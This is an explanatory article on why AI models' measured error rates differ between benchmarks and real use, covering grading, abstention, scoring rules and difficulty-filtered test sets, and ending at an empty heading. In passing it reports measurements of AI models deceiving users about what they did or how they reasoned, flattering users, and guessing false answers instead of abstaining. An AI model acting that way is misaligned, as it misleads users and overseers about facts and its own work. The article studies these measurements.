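# Why AI models' error rates on benchmarks differ from the error rates users meet

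## What does a model's error rate measure?

An AI model's error rate is the share of some stated unit (questions, factual claims, whole responses or tasks) that the model gets wrong. Developers publish error rates when they release a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many of these figures come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. The requests that real people send to a released model are called production traffic. Usage logs record these requests and the model's responses, which makes it possible to calculate a different error rate for what people actually ask.

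A model's error rate on a benchmark can differ greatly from the rate users meet. OpenAI published both kinds of figure for GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the version that reasons at length before answering was wrong on 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives a much lower figure for the same model, which made a major factual error in 4.8% of its responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations.

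Outsiders have also measured error rates far above 4.8%. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of chatbot answers on news topics, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists ChatGPT among the four chatbots in that audit. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things.

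### Five choices behind an error rate

Anyone who measures an error rate has to decide what counts as an error, which unit to count, which questions to ask, how to set up the model, and who grades the responses. Changing any one of these can change the rate a lot, even when the model is the same.

A model's error rate depends on what the tester counts as an error. A model that lacks an answer can guess, or it can abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, and the newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22%. If abstentions count as errors, the error rates are 76% and 78%, so the older model looks slightly better. If only false answers count, the rates are 75% and 26%, because the older model abstained on 1% of the questions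 and the newer one on 52%. OpenAI calls the share of false answers the hallucination rate, a hallucination being a plausible but false statement. The error rate also depends on severity, since the tester has to decide whether a slightly wrong date belongs in the same count as a wrong drug dose. The 4.8% for GPT-5 covers major errors only.

An error rate depends on the unit being counted, because one response can contain many factual claims. The claim-level error rate is the share of individual claims that are wrong, and the response-level error rate is the share of whole responses with at least one error of a stated severity. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and a response makes ten claims. If the errors are independent, the response has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one. In practice errors tend to cluster in the same responses, which lowers the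 response-level rate, but it usually remains well above the claim-level rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) warns of this difference beside its own factuality results. For an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out work in many steps, the natural unit is the whole task. An error partway through may make the task fail, or it may not affect the result because the agent notices and fixes it.

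The choice of questions can change the error rate more than anything else on the list. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives several deception rates for one model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. The rate was 1.6% in production traffic and 5.4% on an adversarial set drawn from the kinds of traffic that had previously led to deception. On questions about scientific figures that testers had removed, the rate was 88.8% when the prompt also required a strict format, such as a bare integer, and 54% when the format was looser. The missing-figure test used a different judging rule, under which any attempt at an answer counted against the model, so the questions don't explain all of the difference between the rates. Even so, a reader who saw only the 88.8% would greatly overestimate how often the model was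 deceptive in ordinary use.

Set-up covers everything around the model: whether it can search the web, how long it may reason, which instructions it receives before the user's message, and which software, called a harness, connects it to its tools. According to figures OpenAI published at launch, GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to a set of real ChatGPT queries contained errors 6.1% of the time with search and 12.0% without it. Changing the harness can make a larger difference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, with one harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. Developers tend to publish the favourable end of such a range. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that its scores are the highest at any level of reasoning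 effort, and that the research set-up may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that people use.

During the same launch, OpenAI gave Astra's rate on an internal factual-error benchmark as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, all within about a day. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. Variation of that size is small relative to a score of 60%, but it is most of an error rate of 4.2%.

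Finally, the measured error rate depends on the grader, the person or model that decides whether a response is wrong. For the realistic prompts, OpenAI used a language model with web access as its grader and had people check claims independently. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. When staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed, so human checks may not be a reliable gold standard. Grading mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If a model is wrong in 2% of its responses, and a grader catches all of those but also wrongly flags 3% of the good ones, the measured rate would be about 5%.

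Benchmarks often avoid this problem by comparing each answer with an official one, but if the official answer is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as an error. *SALUS* (2026), an automated audit of benchmarks in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries, estimates that about 37% of the tasks in the November 2025 update of the BIRD benchmark contain annotation errors, as do about 27% of those in the Spider benchmark.

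### An error rate is an average over questions

One formula connects these choices. Let p(q) be the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to question q. It is a chance because a language model can respond differently to the same question on different tries. Let w(q) be the share of all questions that q makes up in a test or in real use. These shares together are the question distribution, and they add up to 1. The error rate is then

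E = Σ w(q) × p(q)

where the sum runs over all the questions. The definition of an error, the set-up and the grader all go into p(q). The choice of questions goes into w(q). In a benchmark of n questions that count equally, every w(q) is 1/n; in production traffic, w(q) is however often people ask that question. If the unit is the claim, the average runs over claims, so long responses weigh more than short ones.

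The same model therefore has different error rates on different mixes of questions. The table shows this for two invented models and two kinds of question, routine and obscure.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on routine questions | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong on obscure questions | 50% | 40% |
| Error rate on a test with 80% obscure questions | 40.2% | 32.4% |
| Error rate in use with 5% obscure requests | 3.5% | 3.9% |

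Model A's error rates of 40% on the test and 3.5% on users' requests are consistent with each other. Model B makes fewer errors than Model A on the test because it does better on obscure questions, but more in use because it does slightly worse on the routine questions that make up nearly everything people ask.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place every question on a scale of difficulty and treat a benchmark's score as the model's average performance across the difficulties of the questions it happens to include. They also prove that the gap between two models on a benchmark can differ from their gap under the intended mix of questions by no more than the product of two quantities: how far apart the two mixes lie on the difficulty scale, and how steeply the gap between the models changes along it. If the gap under the intended mix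 is larger than that product, the benchmark cannot reverse the models' order.

By the paper's measure, the questions in 10 of 25 popular benchmarks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full scale to be evenly spread. The paper uses an even spread as a neutral default for cases where nobody knows the right mix, so the result doesn't measure how far these benchmarks are from what people ask, which would take data on real requests.

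Benchmark scores are also ambiguous in a way that doesn't involve users. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions while the evidence that they differ on the wider population is weak. Even the wider population contains only questions like those in the test, so a model's accuracy on all possible graduate-level chemistry questions would still be a poor guide to its error rate when people ask for help with an email.

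### Random and selected samples

Nobody grades every response in production traffic, so any error rate for that traffic comes from a sample, and how the responses were chosen matters most. In a random sample every response has the same chance of being chosen, while in a selected sample some responses were more likely to be chosen because of something about them or the requests behind them.

A car mechanic sees a selected sample. Nearly every car that comes into the garage has something wrong with it, so a mechanic who took those cars as typical would believe that almost all cars are broken. To learn what share of cars in town have a fault, someone would have to pick cars at random from the register and inspect them. The garage is still the better place to learn which parts fail. But seeing more cars there would not correct the mechanic's estimate, because they would be selected in the same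 way.

Complaints about chatbots mostly come from people who noticed an error. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* describes a Reddit user who asked about the gross domestic product of various countries and got badly wrong figures. That is good evidence that such errors happen, but almost no evidence of how often. Developers collect cases like this on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and cautions that error rates on this set should be much higher than in production.

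### Ranking models and estimating how often they fail

Developers build tests out of unusual cases mostly because they want to know which of two models is better, and ordinary requests are an inefficient way to find out. Suppose one model errs on 1% of ordinary requests and another on 0.5%. On a thousand representative requests, the first would make about ten errors and the second about five, a difference that luck could easily explain. If harder questions raise the rates to 40% and 20%, two hundred questions would produce about 80 errors and 40, a difference that luck is very unlikely to explain.

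Tests also become less informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-5, recent models did so well on OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content that it no longer showed small changes, so OpenAI built a harder set to replace it. The version in the Astra document draws on cases that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI says there that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic and that the scores for earlier models are meant to show relative performance.

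The relative improvement on a benchmark is sometimes close to the improvement in real use. OpenAI tested its models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, on a fixed set of messages selected because they could draw out a bad response. The score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the older GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster version. In a random sample of responses from early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Neither result shows what share of real responses were sycophantic, because the test used selected messages and OpenAI published only the percentage fall for real traffic.

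One way to estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use is to divide its error rate on hard questions by a fixed number. OpenAI does this in one test for gender stereotypes, dividing the measured rate by ten because the test's more than 600 prompts were chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. This is a reasonable rough guide, but it assumes that one divisor fits every model. For the two invented models in the table, the right divisor would be about 12 for model A and about 8 for model B.

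## How can one model be wrong on 40% of a test and 5% of real requests?

OpenAI's 40% and 4.8% error rates for GPT-5 are both for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and both come from the same section of the system card. For the 40%, the model answered short factual questions without web access, and any wrong answer counted as an error. For the 4.8%, it could search the web and wrote full responses to the kinds of prompts people send to ChatGPT, and only major errors counted. OpenAI also published several results between these two, which partly show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

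### Errors on realistic prompts

Four models answered the realistic prompts with web search available. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes these prompts as anonymized. A grading model identified the factual claims in each response and marked major and minor errors. The table shows the results OpenAI charted next to the same models' error rates on SimpleQA. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking replaced OpenAI o3, also a reasoning model, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

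| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong on SimpleQA, no web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 40% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 52% |

A model can make fewer errors by writing less, so the number of correct claims is a useful check. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, including incorrect ones, and o3 made about 8.8. That difference is too small to explain why gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong 65% less often.

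From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the error rate on SimpleQA fell by only 13%, from 46% to 40%, while the share of responses to realistic prompts with a major error fell by 78%. o3 and gpt-5-main have about the same error rate on SimpleQA, but o3 made a major error in nearly twice as many responses to realistic prompts. The SimpleQA error rate is about 8 times the major-error rate for gpt-5-thinking, 4 times for gpt-5-main, 2.5 times for GPT-4o and twice for o3, so dividing it by a fixed number would not give the major-error rate.

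Later releases also show different relative improvements on different sets of prompts. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, but 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations with flagged factual errors. Both percentages are relative to the predecessor, so they don't show how often the new model is wrong.

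All the figures for realistic prompts depend on the grading model, which agreed with people on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI concluded that the model tended to catch real errors that people missed. If so, human graders would probably have produced lower error rates.

The 75% agreement can't be used as a margin of error for the 4.5%, because the claims that people checked were probably more error-prone, or harder to judge, than gpt-5-thinking's claims in general. If the grader flags 4.5% of claims and people flag fewer, the two can disagree about at most 9% of claims, but they disagreed about 25% of the claims checked. The check also didn't measure how many claims the grader failed to extract.

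### From wrong claims to wrong responses

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that gpt-5-thinking's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. According to the system card, this comparison covers only major errors. Counting every error could give a much higher error rate.

If gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and 4.5% of its claims were wrong, it made 7.2 / 0.955, or about 7.5, claims in all, of which 0.34 were wrong on average. If each claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, the share of responses with at least one error would be

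1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%

The reported 4.8% is about a sixth of that, partly because it doesn't count responses with only minor mistakes. If this were the whole reason, about one wrong claim in seven would have to be major.

Errors may also cluster. A response that confuses two people with the same name can get a whole series of claims wrong but still counts as only one response with an error. Clustering is unlikely to be the whole reason, because each response with an error would need about seven wrong claims, and the average response has only 7.5 claims in total. Differences in response length have a smaller effect. If half the responses made 15 claims and the other half made none, the 29% would fall to 25%.

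The share of responses with any error, major or minor, could therefore be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%. It would reach 34% if no response contained more than one wrong claim. OpenAI did not publish this share, although it is the closest match to SimpleQA's scoring, which counts every wrong answer. Counting only major errors may explain anywhere from very little to most of the gap between 4.8% and 40%.

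OpenAI repeated the study in December 2025 for GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, an AI news site that gives figures from the new system card, the share of gpt-5-thinking's claims that were wrong fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone could hardly explain this. If only one wrong claim in seven were major, responses would need nearly 50 claims each to reach 7.3%. Either the responses contained many more claims than in August, because the prompts or the method of splitting responses into claims had changed, or the grader rated a far larger share of errors as major.

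OpenAI also reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law, tax and news. If that is a rate per claim, as in the August card, long responses could still often contain errors. A response with 50 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, would contain at least one error about 40% of the time.

### Web access and open-ended questions

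Two public tests of open-ended writing help separate the effect of web access from other causes. LongFact asks for detailed responses about specific things, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to grade both. One run listed the claims in a response, and further runs checked them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Every figure is a share of claims.

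| | gpt-5-thinking, no web | gpt-5-thinking, web | o3, no web | o3, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, people, places and other things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Web access accounts for most of the difference between a model's error rates with and without search on the same test, because the questions and the unit of measurement stay the same and the grading instructions barely change. Search cut gpt-5-thinking's error rate by 73% on biographies but by only 36% on concepts, and o3's by 76% and 24%. Biographies are full of dates and job titles, which models can easily get wrong from memory but can easily look up.

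On realistic prompts, search roughly halved the error rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking. If search made the same relative difference to gpt-5-thinking, its 4.8% error rate would have been about 9% without search, still far below 40%.

Removing search from realistic prompts closes only a little of the gap, but adding it to SimpleQA would probably close much more, possibly most of it. OpenAI notes that some models get nearly all of SimpleQA right. Search is the likely reason, since a web page can often settle a question about a single fact. The effect of web access therefore depends on the questions, and no single number of percentage points can describe it.

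The results without web access also apply to some real use. ChatGPT can search by default, but OpenAI points out that many requests from developers' own software do not use browsing tools. Without those tools, errors in specific details can be common. Nature, quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, reported that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, though it made half as many such errors as GPT-4o.

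The effect of the questions is harder to separate from other differences. Without search, gpt-5-thinking was wrong in 3.7% of its claims in biographies and on 40% of SimpleQA questions. Both tests ask for facts from memory, but a biography contains many easy ones. In the example that OpenAI gives its grader, a two-sentence reply about Barack Obama is split into six claims. The first, that Obama is an American politician, counts as much as an obscure date would.

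A model writing a biography can also leave out a date it doesn't know, while a SimpleQA question asks for one specific fact. SimpleQA's makers favoured questions that models got wrong. Its grader compares answers with an official one, while o3 had to check each claim on the web. The published results don't show how much each of these differences adds to the gap.

The choice of test can change which model looks better. Without search, 5.6% of GPT-4o's biography claims were wrong, compared with 24.2% of o3's, yet GPT-4o made more errors on SimpleQA. One possible reason is that o3 put more specific details into its biographies.

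With search, gpt-5-thinking got a larger share of its claims wrong on realistic prompts (4.5%) than on the public tests (at most 1.0%). Real requests may be harder than requests for biographies, but the difference may instead come from the grading. OpenAI describes different grading methods for the two studies, and the December study put the same model at 1.1% on realistic prompts.

### Abstention and rival hallucination rates

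A model's error rate on SimpleQA also depends on how often it abstains. Testers can count wrong answers as a share of all questions, of the questions the model attempted, or of the questions it did not answer correctly. The table gives all three rates.

| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 5% | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 40% | 26% | 75% |
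| Wrong, of attempted questions | 42% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% | 99% |

Dividing a model's false answers by all questions gives the chance that asking a question leads to a false answer. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking. Dividing by attempted questions gives the chance that an answer is false, and by this measure the smaller model did worse. Dividing by questions not answered correctly shows how often a model answers falsely when it doesn't answer correctly. The smaller model did far better on this measure because it abstained on about two-thirds of those questions.

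Two models with the same share of right answers can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them), the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of questions correctly. Llama was wrong on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined to answer 31% and Gemma less than 3%. Declining often also makes a model less useful to people who need an answer, and GPT-5-mini declined about half the questions in the same test.

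The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the share of questions not answered correctly in its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no tools, and their instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. A grading model sorted the responses into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The hallucination rate is

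i / (p + i + a)

At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 61% of questions it did not get right, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 56% of the answers it gave were wrong, rather than 81%.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. By the same arithmetic, about 58% of its attempts were wrong. Its hallucination rate was a third of GPT-5's, but both models were wrong slightly more than half the time when they gave an answer.

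Jackson and colleagues combine knowledge and caution in one score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. An abstention counts as zero, so a model that declined every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first round.

Artificial Analysis released a new version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. At about the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leading scores:

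| | Best | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Right minus wrong (−100 to 100) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48; Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |

These scores imply that Fable 5.1 answered 22% of all questions wrongly (68 minus 22 is 46), which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Someone asking these questions would get right answers more often from Fable 5.1, but would also get wrong answers more than four times as often.

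A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index*, at 1%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't get a question right, so it doesn't show how many questions the model can answer.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

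OpenAI argues that models guess so often partly because benchmarks reward guessing. In the paper behind that argument, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors first show that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, can teach a model to produce falsehoods even if all its training data is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of telling true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. They use the model as the judge, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

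error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, is small if the model's probabilities are about right, as they usually are after pretraining. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small as well. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore often write false ones.

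Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know them from its training data. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that for facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts repeat it. A model without search will therefore have a much higher error rate on a test of rarely mentioned facts than on questions about famous ones.

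A finished product need not make these errors, because further training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday, has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for an abstention, and the tenth may score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

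On SimpleQA, o4-mini answers 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22%, but o4-mini's error rate is 49 percentage points higher. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost even a twentieth of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty into the instructions. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a probability. A wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, a right one would earn one point, and an abstention would count as zero. A model whose chance of being right is p then has an expected score of

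p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a scoring rule under which a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A wrong answer therefore loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine at t = 0.9. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The paper recommends that established benchmarks adopt the rule, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence next to hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

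Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise a model's score when a search finds nothing useful. The paper also acknowledges that its proposal treats all wrong answers as equally bad and suits single factual questions better than biographies, where a response can be partly wrong.

The mathematical proof shows that guessing raises an accuracy score, but not how strongly such scores shape the models that developers release. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA, which suggests that a developer can train a model to abstain even though most benchmarks give no credit for it.

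At least one prominent ranking now penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests that gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. Under these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong scores better by abstaining on any question it has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, also has a 10% weight but counts only correct answers, so a wrong guess there scores the same as abstaining.

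## How does selecting hard questions raise the error rate?

Many test builders, including SimpleQA's, favour questions that models get wrong. This practice, called difficulty selection, can raise the error rate from a few percent to 40% or more without any change in the model.

### Why test builders discard easy questions

A question that every model gets right adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't help rank the models. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and one makes 40 errors and the other 20. If there are 900 questions that both models answer correctly, the test's builder can delete them without changing the ranking. The models still make 40 and 20 errors, but on 100 questions, so their error rates rise from 4% and 2% to 40% and 20%. The shorter test costs about a tenth as much to run, but its error rates no longer apply to the original set of questions.

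As models improve, more of a test's questions become easy for them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, was once difficult for leading models, but by early 2025 they scored above 90% on it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for building a harder test. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it, meaning that they scored so close to the maximum that the test hardly separated them. A model that scores 99% on GPQA Diamond misses two questions, and each question changes its score by about half a percentage point.

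A test can also stop distinguishing between models while their scores are still well below 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.7 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' work, the same models scored 46.2 and 60.5. OpenAI believes the older test is close to a noise ceiling, the level above which differences in score mostly reflect noise in the test itself, and recommends the professional version for measuring further progress.

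### How three tests choose their questions

When OpenAI built SimpleQA in 2024, it required most questions to be ones that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. A question that both models reliably got right, such as what the capital of France is, would not usually qualify.

Humanity's Last Exam has a stricter rule, which screens out questions that leading models can already answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. They tested each question on several models before any person reviewed it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models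 got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped narrow these to the 3,000 questions that the organizers released in early 2025.

If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers also encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices. The rule therefore selected among versions of a question as well as among questions.

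Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were very low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8% (Texas A&M, 2026). By late August 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was Claude Fable 5's 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5's 54.9%. The leaderboard uses only the 2,158 questions that don't involve images.

Agents that can use tools have scored higher. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which covers all 2,500 questions in the current version, lists an April 2026 result of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. Zoom also warns that search engines have indexed copies of the questions, so an agent that searches the web without a filter may find the answers. Even the best of these results leaves an error rate of 35%. By late October, Artificial Analysis had moved the full exam to its list of legacy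 tests and was using HLE-Diamond in its index instead.

OpenAI's harder test for disallowed content, called "challenging prompts", uses prompts from real conversations, unlike the other two tests. Their topics and wording are realistic, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and estimates that only about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses would break its harassment policy.

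OpenAI also runs the challenging prompts without the system-level safeguards that protect the released product, such as software that blocks unsafe output. This is another reason users would meet violations less often than they occur in the test. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards because it keeps changing its policies, graders and prompts.

### How much a filter raises the error rate

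The effect of a filter depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Let p be the chance that a model gets a particular question wrong, and let E[ ] denote the average over all questions in the original pool. The pool's error rate is then E[p].

Suppose the builder tries every question once and keeps those the model gets wrong. A question stays in with probability p, so the builder keeps a share E[p] of the pool. If the model then tries the questions again, the chance that a given question both stays in and defeats the model a second time is p × p. The error rate on the kept questions is therefore

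E[p²] / E[p]

This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, given the question. Take an invented pool in which most questions are easy and a few are very hard:

| Chance of error | Share of the pool | Share of the kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 21% |
| 20% | 8% | 37% |
| 90% | 2% | 42% |
| **Error rate** | **4.3%** | **45%** |

The model's error rate on the whole pool is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.043, or 4.3%. Its error rate on the kept questions is 0.01949 / 0.043 = 0.453, or 45.3%. The same model's error rate is more than ten times as high on the kept questions because the hardest 2% of the pool makes up 42% of them.

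The same formula can be written as

E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where Var(p) is the variance of p, a measure of how much the chance of error varies between questions. If every question had a 4.3% chance of error, the variance would be zero and filtering would have no effect, since the model would have failed the kept questions by bad luck alone. If the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its error rate on the kept questions would be 100%. Real tests fall somewhere between the two.

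About a fifth of the kept questions in the example are easy ones that the model happened to get wrong once. A benchmark builder can keep fewer of these by requiring more failures, or make the test easier by keeping any question the model fails at least once in many attempts. The table shows several rules applied to the same pool of questions.

| Rule for keeping a question | Share of the pool kept | Error rate on a fresh attempt |
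|---|---|---|
| Keep every question | 100% | 4.3% |
| At least 1 wrong answer in 20 attempts | 26% | 13% |
| Wrong on a single attempt | 4.3% | 45% |
| Wrong twice in a row | 1.9% | 78% |
| Wrong five times in a row | 1.2% | 90% |

The rule for short-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam belongs near the bottom of this table, because several models had to answer a question wrong for it to qualify, although different models don't miss exactly the same questions. Error rates of 92% to 97% at launch are about what such a rule should produce, and they depended on the rule as well as on how much the models knew.

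### Why the filtering model does worst

A filter that uses one model's failures is hardest on that model. Let q be another model's chance of getting a question wrong. Its error rate on the questions that the first model failed is

E[pq] / E[p]

which depends on how far the two models find the same questions hard. If their difficulties are unrelated, the second model's error rate on the kept questions is the same as on the whole pool.

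Suppose a second model has the same 4.3% error rate on the invented pool, and a 90% chance of error on 2% of the questions. Only half of these are equally hard for the first model. The first model nearly always gets the other half right, and the second model nearly always gets the rest of the first model's hardest questions right. On the kept questions, the first model would be wrong 45% of the time and the second 27%. A developer who built a test from the first model's failures could then report that the second model makes 40% fewer errors, although the two are equally good on the pool.

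The kept questions also reveal little about the second model's own weaknesses. Questions that are hard only for the second model account for about 21% of its errors on the pool but just 0.2% of the kept questions, because the first model rarely failed them. A test built from an older model's failures can therefore miss problems that first appear in a new model.

A test set built around earlier models' failures would make those models look worse than a newer model of the same quality. The size of this bias depends on which models' failures went into the set. OpenAI uses its challenging prompts to compare old and new models, so the bias could affect those comparisons. SimpleQA has a similar problem with GPT-4o, since OpenAI used that model's false answers to choose questions. This filter may account for part of the difference between GPT-4o's error rate and those of its successors.

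The filter probably explains only a small part of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. If luck in the filtering had mattered a lot, models not used for it would have scored much higher than those that were. But Phan and colleagues evaluated additional models at launch, and every model they tested scored below 10%. Most of the rise to 55% since then must have other causes, chiefly better models, though leaked questions may have helped some agents with web search.

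A filtered test can also understate an improvement. Suppose a developer halves the chance of error on every question in the invented pool except the hardest 2%. The error rate on the pool falls by 29%, from 4.3% to about 3.1%, but the rate on the kept questions falls by only 8%, from 45% to 42%. This may be one reason gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 was much smaller on SimpleQA than on realistic prompts, although the two tests also differed in web access and grading.

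### Humanity's First Exam

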